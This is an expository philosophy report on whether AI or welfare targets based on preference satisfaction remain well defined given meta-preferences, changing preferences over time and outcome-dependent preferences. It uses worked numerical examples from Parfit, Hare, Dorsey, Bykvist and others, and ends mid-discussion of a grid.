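# Can an AI coherently aim to satisfy preferences that are about other preferences?

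## What a preference-satisfaction target is, and four ways its verdicts can fail

A preference-satisfaction target is a goal for a system, or a standard of welfare, that scores outcomes by how far they satisfy someone's preferences. The idea comes from economics. Nineteenth-century economists largely assumed that people pursue pleasure, and that "utility" is the amount of pleasure a thing brings. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure it accurately, and later economists took preferences as basic and defined utility in terms of them. Utilitarian philosophers had relied on the same notion of pleasure, and some replaced it with the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the economists' formal tools, so a system that learns a "reward function" from people's choices is usually interpreted as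 learning what they prefer.

Most things people want are outside their own heads, such as peanuts, a dry cellar or a pay rise. But a smoker may also want to want cigarettes less, and a student may want next year's wishes to count for more than today's. These wants are about the preferences that the target uses to compute its score, and the score may not stay well defined once they are included.

### Preference, strength and satisfaction

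The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a comparison someone makes between two things, as when Ann prefers the apple to the banana. A desire, or want, has one object, as when Ann wants an apple. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* switches freely between preferences and desires. This does little harm if "Ann wants an apple" is short for "Ann prefers having an apple to not having one."

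A ranking doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Ranking A over B over C fits the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 equally well. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure strength of preference. Suppose we assign A the value 1 and C the value 0. If Ann is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B has the value 0.7. Because the 0 and 1 are arbitrary, this method measures only the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's options. Comparing Ann's 0.7 with Ben's, or with Ann's own after her preferences change, requires a further assumption.

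A desire that P is satisfied if P is the case. The person doesn't have to feel satisfied, and Heathwood (2015) notes in *Desire-Fulfilment theory* that, on the standard theories, they don't even have to know that P is the case. If a woman wants her brother's ship to reach port, her desire is satisfied when it docks, even if his letter telling her so takes a month to arrive.

The simplest target adds up the strengths of the desires that an outcome satisfies. If Ann wants the apple with strength 5 and a quiet evening with strength 3, an outcome where she gets the apple but has noisy neighbours scores 5. Some versions also subtract the strengths of frustrated desires, which would lower the score to 2. The examples below omit this subtraction except where it matters.

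### A theory of welfare and an objective for a machine

Philosophers use this rule as a theory of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Designers can also hand it to a machine as the thing to maximise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, borrowed the word "preferentist" from the welfare literature for the approach behind the machine version. They stated its core, for a system with a single user, as the thesis that the system should act so as to maximise the satisfaction of that user's preferences. (They set the thesis out in order to reject it.)

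A defect in a theory of welfare need not be a defect in an AI's objective. Derek Parfit imagined injecting someone with an addictive drug and then supplying it for life, a case that Heathwood (2019) discusses in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* Every morning the person wakes with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and gets it. The dose brings no pleasure, and the desire brings no pain so long as the dose arrives within the hour. If a theory of welfare counts this as a benefit, that counts against the theory even if nobody ever makes such a drug, because the theory has to be right about every possible life. The designer of a program that only picks somebody's next song can ignore the case, because the program can't create such a desire. But a system that can shape what people want could create a desire in order to satisfy it, so its designer has to take the case into account.

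Conversely, a machine may have to act on comparisons that a theory of welfare can leave open. Someone choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best has no need to rank the other four, and a philosopher can say that there is no fact about how they rank. But a machine that has to choose between two of those four will do something. If her preferences don't determine what it does, a tie-breaking rule or an accident of the code will.

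### Which preferences go into the score

A person's stated preferences are the ones they report, their actual preferences are the ones they have, and their idealised preferences are the ones they would have under better conditions. Zinke and the encyclopedia both cite Richard Arneson's list of those conditions: thorough deliberation, all the relevant information, a calm mood, clear thinking and no errors of reasoning. For example, a man may tell his doctor that he does not want a cigarette when he actually wants one badly. His idealised preference depends on whether he would still want one after a clear look at the evidence.

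Choices are another way to infer actual preferences, but they can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who turns down the last apple in the fruit basket but would have taken it had there also been an orange. Her choices seem to show that she prefers nothing to an apple and an apple to nothing. She is being polite, but an observer who records only the available fruit and her choice would not learn that.

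Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, reported an apparent consensus among defenders of desire theories that idealised desires are the ones that count. In the 2019 paper, Heathwood sides with actual desires. Idealising protects a target from misinformed wants, but there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's idealised desires from their present wants and circumstances, which is a problem for a theory and a bigger one for a machine.

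Preferences also differ in what they are about. A first-order preference is about something other than one's own preferences or welfare. A meta-preference is about preferences, as when an addict prefers not to prefer smoking. Zinke arranges these in a hierarchy, where a preference can be about other preferences only if they are of a lower order. A global preference, in Parfit's sense, is about one's life as a whole or some part of it taken as a whole, and a local preference is about anything smaller. The two distinctions are independent, so a global preference may be a meta-preference, such as wanting a life with few cravings, or not, such as wanting to have lived as a sailor.

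Local and global preferences can disagree about Parfit's drug. If each morning's desire for it has a strength of 9, satisfying that desire every day adds 3,285 a year to the local sum, so addicting someone appears to benefit them. But most people, asked which whole life they prefer, will choose the one without the addiction. Parfit suggested for this reason that desire theorists use global preferences instead. Heathwood replies that this brings back a different problem. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five others prefers, on the whole, the life that ends there, but it is hard to believe that this life is the best one *for him*. Both ways of counting can therefore misjudge what is good for a person, and a designer who picks one has made a substantive choice about welfare.

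### The thing wanted, or the want being met

Suppose people want the rain forest to survive for its own sake, and their wanting this gives something value. *Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg, 1996) distinguishes two views about what has that value. Rabinowicz defends the object version, which says that the forest's survival has value. Österberg defends the satisfaction version, which says that the value lies in people getting what they want.

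The difference matters once wants can vary, even though the want is met exactly when the forest survives. Suppose Ann has a want of strength 5 that the forest survive, and it does. The number of fish in the Amazon happens to be even (the fish example is Zinke's), and Ann does not care whether it is. A drug would give her a want of strength 8 that the number be even, and would change nothing else.

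| How the target scores outcomes | Leave Ann alone | Give her the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction version | 5 | 13 |
| Object version, by the wants she has now | 5 | 5 |
| Object version, by the wants she would have on the drug | 13 | 13 |
| Object version, each outcome by the wants people have in it | 5 | 13 |

On the satisfaction version the drug adds 8, because a met want now exists where none did. On the object version, so long as one set of wants judges both outcomes, the drug adds nothing: the fish are even in number either way. (An exception is someone who already wants to have more of her wants met. Then having them is itself a thing wanted.)

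As the last row shows, an object version can still count it as a gain to create wants in order to meet them. Rabinowicz's version avoids this by using the preferences people actually have, even when judging imaginary worlds where they have others. But van Roojen (1996) argued that the best motives for the view fit better with letting the preferences of each world's inhabitants set the values in that world, which makes creating wants in order to meet them count as a gain again. This change also helps explain why Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, could concede for argument's sake that the two versions never differ over how well off a person is, and still prefer the object version for its account of why things are good for people.

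Rabinowicz's case for the object version begins from motives. In *Värde grundat på preferens* (1996), he gives the example of someone who wants to understand relativity theory purely out of curiosity. This person wants to understand the theory, and may be indifferent to the further fact that doing so satisfies a desire of theirs. That seems right as psychology, but the object version separates value from anyone's welfare. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) point out that on this version a world in which no one prefers anything could still be valuable, provided that people in the actual world favour what it contains. They conclude that the view is not a form of utilitarianism. This should concern anyone who wants a standard of welfare, though it may not concern a designer.

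Desires can also arise without a drug. Heathwood discusses Lois, a museum visitor who overhears a remark about how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur and forms a desire not to be. That desire is immediately satisfied. On the simple satisfaction version, she is now better off than if she had heard nothing, which is hard to believe. Heathwood proposes counting only desires that involve genuine attraction to their object. This excludes Lois's desire, but it would not exclude a desire created by a drug that produced genuine attraction.

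### Conflict

Preferences conflict when no available outcome satisfies them all. In Zinke's example, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and Ben wants to honeymoon by the sea, but they can afford only one trip and will not go separately. If Ann's preference has strength 6 and Ben's has strength 4, the mountains score 6 and the sea scores 4.

Ben loses out, but the standard has not failed. It ranks outcomes by how much satisfaction they contain, and it can do that consistently even when no outcome satisfies everyone. The same is true when one person's preferences conflict, and adding a meta-preference does not by itself make the conflict worse. If a smoker's desire for a cigarette has strength 4 and their desire to be rid of the craving has strength 7, giving them the cigarette scores 4 and curing the craving scores 7, so the verdict is to cure it.

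Resolving a conflict between preferences requires putting their strengths on a common scale. Suppose a tenant compares three flats on rent, light and quiet. Rent gives flats A, B and C 5, 3 and 0 points, light gives them 0, 4 and 3, and quiet gives them 1, 0 and 2. The totals are 6, 7 and 5, so B wins. If the tenant instead ignores the size of the scores and prefers whichever flat does better on more criteria, A beats B on rent and quiet, B beats C on rent and light, and C beats A on light and quiet, so the ranking is circular. The problem extends beyond majority counting. The encyclopedia cites a 1986 proof by Steedman and Krause that no rule can turn such partial rankings into a complete and consistent overall ranking while meeting four seemingly plausible conditions. Ordinary conflict is therefore harmless only when someone can say how much weight each preference has, and people often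 disagree about that or do not know.

### Contradiction, ungrounded verdicts and a standard the optimiser can choose

Circular preferences lead to a contradiction if the target has to respect all of them. With three options, A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A, so A would need a higher score than itself, which is impossible.

A single preference about preferences can produce a contradiction. Suppose Cara's only want is that this very want go unmet. If it is unmet, things are as she wants, so it is met. If it is met, things are as she wants, so it is unmet. Zinke's hierarchy excludes Cara's want because no preference in it can be about itself. This also excludes harmless preferences, such as the wish that nobody interfere with any of one's preferences, including this one, and Zinke grants that such wishes have no place at any level. Banning self-reference may not be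 enough, since a desire to be badly off doesn't refer to itself, but satisfying it can affect the welfare it is about.

Dev has the opposite problem. His only want, of strength 5, is that this very want be met. It is met if we count it as met, for a score of 5, and unmet if we count it as unmet, for a score of 0. Both answers are consistent and nothing else in the world favours either, so the verdict is ungrounded. This differs from a tie, which is a definite verdict that two options are equally good, because 5 and 0 are competing verdicts on the same outcome. It also differs from ignorance, because there is no hidden fact about Dev to discover. A convention would help Dev, for example that a want with nothing else to support it counts as unmet. No convention of that sort helps Cara, because counting her want as either met or unmet leads to a contradiction.

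Rabinowicz traces a case similar to Dev's to the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. If our only preference were that our preferences be satisfied, there would be no preferences to satisfy. Rabinowicz uses this as an objection to the whole satisfaction version, which seems too broad because people also want other things, such as peanuts. But the objection does apply to any part of a score that depends only on other parts of the score.

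In the remaining kind of failure every verdict is consistent and definite. Ann has a banana and wants an apple, with strength 5. A machine can fetch the apple and score 5, or make her want the banana with strength 9 and score 9. The arithmetic is fine. The trouble is that the optimiser has picked the standard that judges it, so a high score is no longer evidence that it did anything for Ann. Zinke takes this to the limit with a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes every unsatisfied preference and then creates the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. (If frustrated wants subtract from the score, the deletions alone are a gain.)

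Ann presumably wants nobody to tamper with her wants, but Zinke argues that this meta-preference would not protect her, because the machine should change it first. The machine should work down from the top of her hierarchy of preferences, or change all the relevant ones at once if there is no top. A wish against tampering that also covers itself would protect her slightly more, because removing it violates it, but that violation is a single loss outweighed by gains everywhere else.

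Forbidding all changes to preferences would be too strict. Zinke also describes a teenager with a terrible voice who longs to be a pop star, and a parent who steers her towards painting or sports does not seem to wrong her. Zinke tries out the rule of satisfying people's existing preferences and changing them only when they can't be satisfied. This gives sensible answers in both cases, but Zinke finds no justification for it in preference satisfaction itself, which gives no reason to put existing preferences ahead of new ones. Zinke suspects that any rationale would have to come from something like the person's autonomy.

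## Preferences about what one will want later

Preferences also change without anyone adjusting them, and people often have views about the change before it happens. R. M. Hare, a British philosopher who tried to derive preference utilitarianism from the logic of moral language, classified preferences by when a person has them and when the thing preferred would happen. *Logic, Fact and Representation*, a study of Hare's theory, illustrates his three classes with a smoker at his desk. The smoker wants a cigarette now, which is a now-for-now preference. He knows that in an hour he will want another, which will be a then-for-then preference. But he would also like, now, to have the willpower to refuse that second cigarette, which is a now-for-then preference.

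Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) sets out a "requirement of prudence", that everyone should have an overriding preference now for maximising the satisfaction of their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. This gives no weight to now-for-then preferences, which are present preferences about what happens later. If the smoker's wish for willpower has strength 7 and the later craving has strength 4, smoking in an hour scores 4 and refusing scores 0. The rule can still favour refusing, because the smoker will also want healthy lungs when he is sixty, and that then-for-then preference may outweigh the craving.

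The rule is slightly awkward because the overriding preference that Hare requires is itself a now-for-then preference, one held now about what happens later. He therefore has to readmit one preference of the kind he excluded and give it priority over the others. He introduced the requirement as a simplifying assumption and later said he could do without it. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc, and explores the idea that now-for-then preferences are ill-formed. Hajdin grants that this idea would be easier to accept if genuine now-for-then preferences were extremely rare and most apparent ones were misleading ways of expressing something else. Wills are a reason to doubt that they are rare, since people who make them seem to have genuine preferences about what happens later.

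Persson raised a more serious objection in 1983, which *Logic, Fact and Representation* endorses. When someone's view today differs from the view they will have later, it is probably because different beliefs will be on their mind. Suppose a man decides before a party not to drive home, knowing that after six drinks he will want to. Hare's rule favours the later preference, but surely it is more prudent to act on the earlier, clearer view. Hare could reply that he counts only preferences that would survive exposure to logic and the facts, which the drinker's would not. The paper answers that whether a preference survives depends on the person who is exposed to them. A preference that a woman would give up today might survive the same test in twenty years, once she has become a different sort of person, even if she has good grounds now for thinking that its basis will be confused.

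### Wants that lapse

Many conflicts between preferences held at different times are only apparent. Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that some desires are "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". For example, someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still want to swim then, which makes the preference persistence-conditional.

Suppose the wish to swim has strength 6, and by moonrise the swimmer is cold and wants, with strength 4, to stay on the sand. If the earlier wish is unconditional and still counts, swimming wins by 6 to 4. If it is persistence-conditional, it has lapsed, and staying wins by 4 to 0. A lapsed wish is neither satisfied nor frustrated, much as a bet on a cancelled race is neither won nor lost, so even a score that penalises frustration should subtract nothing for it. Nobody has to decide how to weigh the past against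 the present. (There is a cost: a helper who can't provide the swim can avoid the penalty by talking the swimmer out of wanting it.)

Parfit thinks this condition is natural for desires whose fulfilment we expect to give us satisfaction, because fulfilling a desire no longer satisfies us once the desire has gone. Other desires don't have this condition. For example, a traveller hears a stranger on a train describe her ambitions and comes to strongly want her to succeed, while knowing the desire will fade and they will never meet again. People who expect death to be the end also can't make their wishes about what happens afterwards depend on still having those wishes.

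Parfit's main example is a man who works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a fund for it. If asked, he would say he wants Venice saved even if he later stops caring about it. Then a new passion takes over and he does stop caring. Should he keep paying? Suppose his concern for Venice had strength 8, the new passion has strength 9, and he has five years to live. By strength alone, the new passion outweighs Venice by 9 to 8. If we multiply strength by years, Venice outweighs the new passion by 400 (8 × 50) to 45 (9 × 5). An AI whose target used the second calculation would keep taking his money for something he doesn't want and will never want again.

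Parfit aimed the example at the Self-interest Theory, which says the rational thing to do is whatever is best for one's own life as a whole. If a defender of that theory understands "best" as desire fulfilment and appeals to neutrality between times, they have to say that it makes no difference when someone has a desire. This would apply to a man who wanted above all to be a poet from the age of seven to twenty-four, and wanted it whatever he might want later. He would have a strong reason to write poems in middle age, even with no desire at all to write them. Most people will find this hard to believe. But if he may ignore desires because they are past, it becomes harder to explain why he must give full weight to desires he doesn't have yet.

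Hare provisionally left out past preferences that the person no longer has, which gives the easy answer about the poet but leaves Parfit's question about the future open. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper argues that ignoring desires we have lost does not commit Parfit to indifference about how events after our deaths affect our desires, because the inference from one to the other equivocates. Luper also doubts Parfit's case for ignoring lost desires.

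### Why ideals are harder

The man who stopped caring about Venice may have lost interest, or he may have decided that saving old cities is a waste of money. In the second case, his earlier desire rested on a value judgement that he now rejects, and Parfit finds it plausible that he can rationally ignore that desire. Parfit makes an exception for changes that we regard as corruption. Applying the same reasoning to future desires causes trouble.

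Thomas Nagel described a young man who values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotion, and who believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If his values are only tastes, it is sensible to keep some options open for his older self, which might mean not signing petitions that could embarrass him later. But he may think his older self's values are worthless. Parfit argues that giving equal weight to what he thinks justified and what he thinks contemptible would be "clearly irrational", and may even be logically impossible.

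We can't remove this conflict by adding a persistence condition, which would count a preference only while the person still holds it. Someone who campaigns against torture wants it to end even if she stops caring about it, because she thinks torture is bad whether or not she minds it, so adding the condition would misrepresent what she wants. If she later comes to think the campaign was naive, she may hold that view just as unconditionally.

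Parfit finds that deferring to whichever self is wiser gives her little guidance in advance. If she can predict a particular change of mind and believes the later view will be better justified, she has in effect already changed her mind. If she expects her judgement to decay, like the poets Parfit mentions who choose worse and worse in each new edition of their selected poems, she should side with her earlier view, which she still holds. A sceptical argument for treating all her views alike is that it seems arrogant to assume the present ones are right. Parfit replies that, by the same argument, she should also give equal weight to the ideals of everyone else who is as likely to be right as she is.

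In *Prudence*, Bricker meets the same obstacle when trying to say what a prudent life is. Bricker wants the answer to be objective and fixed by the person's own concept of the good, but the concepts a person holds at different times may conflict radically.

Parfit's argument is about someone who has to act on values while holding them, so it may not fully carry over to the aim of satisfying preferences. A trustee or a piece of software doesn't have to share the values it weighs, so it can weigh the young man's 8 against the older man's 6 without contradiction. But this weighing treats both sets of ideals as tastes with strengths attached, and neither man would accept that as a description of what he cares about.

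### Is there a total to maximise?

Richard Brandt saw a more basic problem. In a 1979 passage that Dorsey (2011) quotes at length in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, he says it is "unintelligible" to propose that a benevolent person should maximise the satisfaction of all the desires someone has over a lifetime. Suppose his six-year-old son decides to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Hardly any parent would plan for this, and adults pay no attention to their own past desires either. So some desires don't count, and the proposal doesn't specify which.

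*Logic, Fact and Representation* reports that Brandt also asked whether a sadistic wish that lasts for one angry hour should count 1/720 as much as one that lasts for a month. The answer can determine which of two conflicting preferences prevails. Suppose that for one hour of a month a woman wants her brother's wedding to be a disaster, with strength 9, and for the other 719 hours she wants it to go well, with strength 1. The wish for disaster outweighs the other by 9 to 1 if duration is irrelevant, but is outweighed by 719 to 9 if each hour counts separately.

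Dorsey replies that a child's wish to ride a roller coaster at fifty is almost always persistence-conditional (he wants the ride only if he will still want it then), so if the wish fades there is nothing to satisfy. Even if the boy wants the ride regardless of what he will want at fifty, a parent has good evidence that the man will want something else more (Dorsey suggests a detective novel and a glass of bourbon), so planning the ride would probably do more harm than good. If the parent somehow knows that the man will be indifferent, Dorsey accepts that arranging the ride would benefit the boy. He finds this plausible because the parent has made a child's wish for his future come true.

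These replies give some reason to think that lifetime desire satisfaction isn't absurd, but they don't settle how to count duration or whether a desire keeps its weight after its owner has lost it. "Unintelligible" seems too strong, because each way of settling those questions gives an intelligible total. But "maximise the satisfaction of her desires over her life" describes several different targets, and the same wedding can score well on one and badly on another.

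### When a satisfied desire benefits someone

One way to choose among those targets is to ask when a person benefits from a satisfied desire. In Dorsey's example, a woman in 2010 wants, with strength 8, to climb Everest in 2012. She loses that desire during 2011. In 2012 circumstances force her up the mountain anyway, and she wants, with strength 3, not to be there. Frustrated desires subtract from the score.

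| View | Her score for 2010 | Her score for 2012 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-of-object: the benefit comes when the thing happens | 0 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 5 |
| Concurrentism: she benefits only if she wants the thing while it happens | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Time-of-desire: the benefit comes when she wants the thing | 8 | −3 | 5 |

On the time-of-object view, 2012 was a good year for her, although by then she no longer wanted the climb. Dorsey objects that this gives up a main attraction of desire theories, which is that nothing counts as good for people if they don't care about it. Concurrentism, which Heathwood proposed in 2005, avoids this result. But it makes a desire about the future irrelevant unless the desire lasts until its object arrives, and many desires are about the future. Desire theorists usually allow that a ship docking on the other side of the world can benefit a sister who hasn't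 heard the news. Dorsey sees no principled reason to accept distance in space but reject distance in time.

That leaves the time-of-desire view, which Dorsey defends. On this view, a climb in 2012 makes 2010 a better year for the woman, though it changes nothing she felt in 2010. Ben Bradley finds this strange. His example is Kate, a pianist who practises all September for a concert at the end of the month. We would say her work benefits her at the concert, and it seems odd to add that the concert made her well off during the weeks of practice, when she was supposedly making a sacrifice. Dorsey replies that she did sacrifice films and evenings with friends, which she wanted. Whether early September was worse for her on the whole depends on whether she wanted those things more, at the time, than she wanted the concert to go well.

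A case about Alzheimer's disease poses a harder problem for the view. At thirty, someone wants never to get the disease, and the desire ends when the illness begins. The illness begins at fifty in life A and at seventy-nine in life B, and the person dies at eighty in both. The desire is frustrated in both lives, but it lasts 20 years in A and 49 in B. B therefore contains 29 more years of frustrated desire and seems worse on this view, even though A contains 29 more years of dementia. Dorsey answers that people also want to be ill for as short a time as possible, and that the disease frustrates many other desires. If we assume all of that away, Dorsey accepts that B is worse and says this isn't so implausible.

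Counting past desires can lead to advice that seems silly. Suppose a man wanted yesterday, with strength 8, to play the organ today, but today he has a slight aversion to it, of strength 1. Over his life, playing scores 8 − 1 = 7 and not playing scores −7, so he should play. Dorsey suggests keeping the account of welfare and changing the rule for action, so that people have prudential reason to promote only present and future benefits. If time travel were possible, a man might send a book of knock-knock jokes to his twelve-year-old self, who would enjoy it more. Someone who cares more about his future than his past would keep the book, but this wouldn't show that pleasure isn't good.

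However, a system that follows the new rule will make plans that it can foresee abandoning. Yesterday, playing the organ today offered a present benefit of 8 and a future cost of 1, so the best plan was to play. Today only the cost is left, so it is best to cancel. The system would therefore have had a reason yesterday to pay for a booking that nobody could cancel.

### Preferences about future preferences, and the addict

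People have three kinds of preference about their future preferences. The first is about which preferences they will have, as when a smoker wants his craving to stop. The second is about whether others should act on those preferences, as when he asks his wife not to give him cigarettes however much he begs. The third is about whether their preferences should change at all, as when he dislikes the idea of a pill that rewrites his tastes, even to his advantage. A man could consistently want his craving to stop, want his wife to respect his requests until it does, and refuse the pill.

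It is fairly easy to tell whether his wish to lose the craving or his wish to avoid the pill has been satisfied, because each depends only on what is true of his psychology. (Few people object to all change in their preferences. They mostly object to some ways of changing, such as taking a drug, and accept others, such as argument or experience.) The request to his wife is different, because it is about how much his other preferences should count.

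Parfit's example of an addict who never runs out of the drug shows how much can depend on preferences about which desires to have. Suppose the addict's craving each morning has strength 9, the wish not to be an addict has strength 2, and everything else in life is the same with or without the addiction.

| | Left alone | Addicted |
|---|---|---|
| Craving for the dose | absent: 0 | satisfied: +9 |
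| Wish not to be an addict | satisfied: +2 | frustrated: −2 |
| Sum for each day | 2 | 7 |
| Sum for each year | 730 | 2,555 |
| Global preference before the first injection | preferred | |
| Global preference after years of addiction | preferred | |

The sum favours addiction by 1,825 a year. Whoever gives the injection therefore does the addict a favour on what Parfit calls a Summative theory, but harms the addict on a Global theory, which counts only global preferences. A wish not to be an addict would reverse the sum only if it were stronger than 4.5, half the strength of the craving, and a stronger drug could then reverse it again.

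Parfit argues that we shouldn't leave a desire out of the sum just because the person would prefer not to have it. His example is pain. Someone in agony intensely wants not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have that desire, since without it the state wouldn't be painful. If we ignored the desire, agony would not be bad for them. Heathwood instead counts only desires that involve genuine attraction. If the addict merely goes after the dose, we drop the 9, and being left alone wins by 2 to −2, unless the drug also makes the dose attractive.

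Global preferences have another advantage over sums, according to Parfit. He imagines choosing between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living. If each superb day scores 100 and each dull day scores 1, the dull life has the higher total after 5,000 years, but most of us would still choose the fifty years.

But the addict is an unusually easy case for a Global theory, because the person prefers the life without addiction both before and after the injection. If the drug also made people glad to be addicts, the injection would change their global preferences, and the theory would need a rule for choosing between the earlier and later ones.

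### Asking to be overruled

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs them to untie him. This self-binding request is the reverse of a persistence-conditional preference, because Ulysses wants to stay tied up especially if he stops wanting to.

Most self-binding is less dramatic. Parfit describes someone who decides to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes, preferring a moment's agony to long discomfort, but changes his mind when the time comes. Parfit explains such reversals by the way people discount the future. They care less about events that are further off, and their concern falls most steeply over the near future.

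One formula with this shape divides the size of a reward by one plus the number of months until it arrives. Suppose someone who discounts this way can have a reward of 10 at the start of May or 15 at the start of June. At the start of March, the rewards are worth 10/3 = 3.3 and 15/4 = 3.8, so the person prefers the June reward. At the start of May, they are worth 10 and 7.5, so the person prefers the May reward. Someone who discounts by a constant 20% a month values them at 6.4 and 7.7 in March and at 10 and 12 in May. This second person prefers the June reward both times, so only the first has a use for a locked savings account.

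Hare's requirement of prudence correctly implies that Ulysses's crew should leave him tied up. Suppose that he wants to be free with strength 50 while the song lasts, and that if he survives he will satisfy desires worth 20 a day for ten years. Those later desires total 73,000, which far outweighs 50. Surprisingly, his instructions don't affect this calculation, so the crew should leave him tied up even if he gave none.

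The request matters more when the later self never comes to agree with it. Suppose Nagel's young man gives a friend his savings to donate to a radical party when the man turns forty, whatever he says then. At forty he wants the money for a house, and he keeps wanting it for the rest of his life. Hare's requirement is met if the friend returns the money to the man. If now-for-then preferences count as well, the answer depends on how strong the younger man's preference was and whether it still counts as much after he changes his mind. The man can follow Parfit's claim that people should act on the values they hold now at either age, but the friend can't use it to decide whether to obey the younger man or the older one.

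One could tell these cases apart by asking what the person will approve of afterwards. Ulysses will be grateful for the ropes, and the man of forty will resent the donation. But this test works only if the intervention doesn't itself cause the approval. Otherwise, an injection that made people glad of their addiction would pass.

### When two selves defer to each other

Someone who makes a self-binding request wants others to ignore her later preference. If her preference is persistence-conditional, she wants it to yield to a later one. When the earlier and later selves both have preferences of this sort about each other, the target can fail in several ways. The example in the table below is this report's own. Mira owns her family's old house, and when she is sixty, a trustee must keep or sell it. The trustee counts both what she wanted at thirty and what she wants at sixty.

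| At thirty, Mira wants | At sixty, Mira wants | Consistent ways to fill in what she wants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| to keep it, whatever she wants at sixty (strength 6) | to sell it, whatever she wanted at thirty (strength 4) | one: keep at thirty, sell at sixty | conflict, which keeping wins by 6 to 4 |
| whatever she wants at sixty | to sell it, whatever she wanted at thirty | one: sell at both ages | sell |
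| whatever she wants at sixty | whatever she wanted at thirty | two: keep at both ages, or sell at both ages | ungrounded |
| whatever she wants at sixty | the opposite of what she wanted at thirty | none | contradiction |

If each self wants to override the other, their preferences conflict, but the trustee can still compare how strong those preferences are. If only the younger Mira defers, there is no problem, because she defers to an older self who has a preference about the house itself.

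If Mira at thirty wants whatever she will want at sixty, and at sixty wants whatever she wanted at thirty, her preferences don't determine whether to keep or sell the house. Suppose that at thirty she wanted to keep it. Then at sixty she wants to keep it too, out of loyalty to her younger self, which is what the younger Mira's deference requires. Selling would fit equally well. Each answer is a fixed point, meaning that applying both rules to it gives the same answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a gap in someone's preferences "multiply resolvable" when there are several ways to fill it and nothing determines which is right, and Mira's gap is of this kind. Two friends who each want to eat wherever the other wants to eat have the same problem.

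In the last row, suppose that Mira at thirty wants to keep the house. Then at sixty she wants to sell it. But at thirty she wants whatever she will want at sixty, so at thirty she also wants to sell it. This is impossible, because nobody can strictly prefer keeping to selling and also selling to keeping. Supposing that she wants to sell at thirty leads to the same contradiction. *Prudence for Changing Selves* describes a related case, in which someone would prefer being single if married and being married if single.

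The contradiction depends on the assumption that Mira prefers one option to the other. If she can be indifferent, she can consistently be indifferent at both ages, because the reverse of indifference is indifference. But this solution fails if, at sixty, she would want to sell whenever her younger self had no preference. Indifference at thirty would then lead to a wish to sell at sixty, and so to a wish to sell at thirty, which contradicts her indifference at that age.

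Ranking the dates, for instance by letting the later Mira decide, settles the first row in favour of selling but doesn't settle the last two. In those rows, the later Mira's preference refers to the earlier Mira's, which refers to hers in turn, so giving her full authority still doesn't determine what the trustee should do with the house. The trustee needs at least one of the two Miras to want something about the house that doesn't depend on what the other wants.

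## Preferences that depend on which outcome comes about

Mira's two selves caused trouble because each wanted whatever the other wanted, or the opposite. Similar trouble can arise when a person's preferences depend on what happens to her, even if nobody's preferences mention anyone else's. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives two examples of such outcome-dependent preferences. In the career example, a philosopher must choose between a teaching job in Oxford and a career as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and she will come to prefer whichever career she chooses. In the marriage example, a bachelor knows that marrying would give him perfectionist ideas about marriage, so he would prefer to be single. If he stays single, his standards will be lower and he will prefer to be married.

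So the philosopher will be glad of whichever life she chooses, and the bachelor will regret whichever he chooses. We need their preferences to judge which life is better for each of them, but those preferences depend on which life they choose.

Giving priority to earlier or later preferences doesn't help, because the conflict is between lives a person might lead, not between times within one life. Bykvist stipulates that the lives are equally long and that the person holds each attitude with the same strength throughout a life. The problem also arises for some philosophers who think that more than preferences matters. They hold that a life goes well when it contains objectively worthwhile things that the person endorses. If marriage and single life are equally worthwhile, and preferences break the tie, they still have to choose between the husband's preference and the bachelor's.

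### Bykvist's grid

Bykvist represents these cases with a grid. Each row contains the attitudes the person would have if she led one particular life, and each column is a life she judges. These numbers fit the career example:

| | Her view of life in Oxford | Her view of life in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives in Sweden | 6 | 8 |

A positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is neutral. In Oxford she is neutral about her life there and dislikes the thought of living in Sweden. In Sweden she likes both lives but prefers the one in Sweden. For the marriage example, the husband's row could be −2 for marriage and 0 for single life, and the bachelor's row could be 8 for marriage and 6 for single life.

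The grid needs signs because a preference between two things doesn't show whether someone likes either of them. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but they probably dislike having one and are neutral about not having one. If satisfying the preference were enough to benefit them, we could improve their lives by giving them extra aversions to headaches they don't have. Bykvist therefore says something is good for a person only if she favours it, meaning roughly that she is drawn to it, enjoys it or sees it in a good light.

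### The contradiction

Two principles seem hard to deny. According to World-Bound Well-Being, a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it. According to Dominance, if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the life she prefers is better for her. The grid below uses the numbers from Bykvist's fourth case, with a village and a city added only to make the numbers easier to follow.

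| | Her view of village life | Her view of city life |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives in the village | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives in the city | 8 | 6 |

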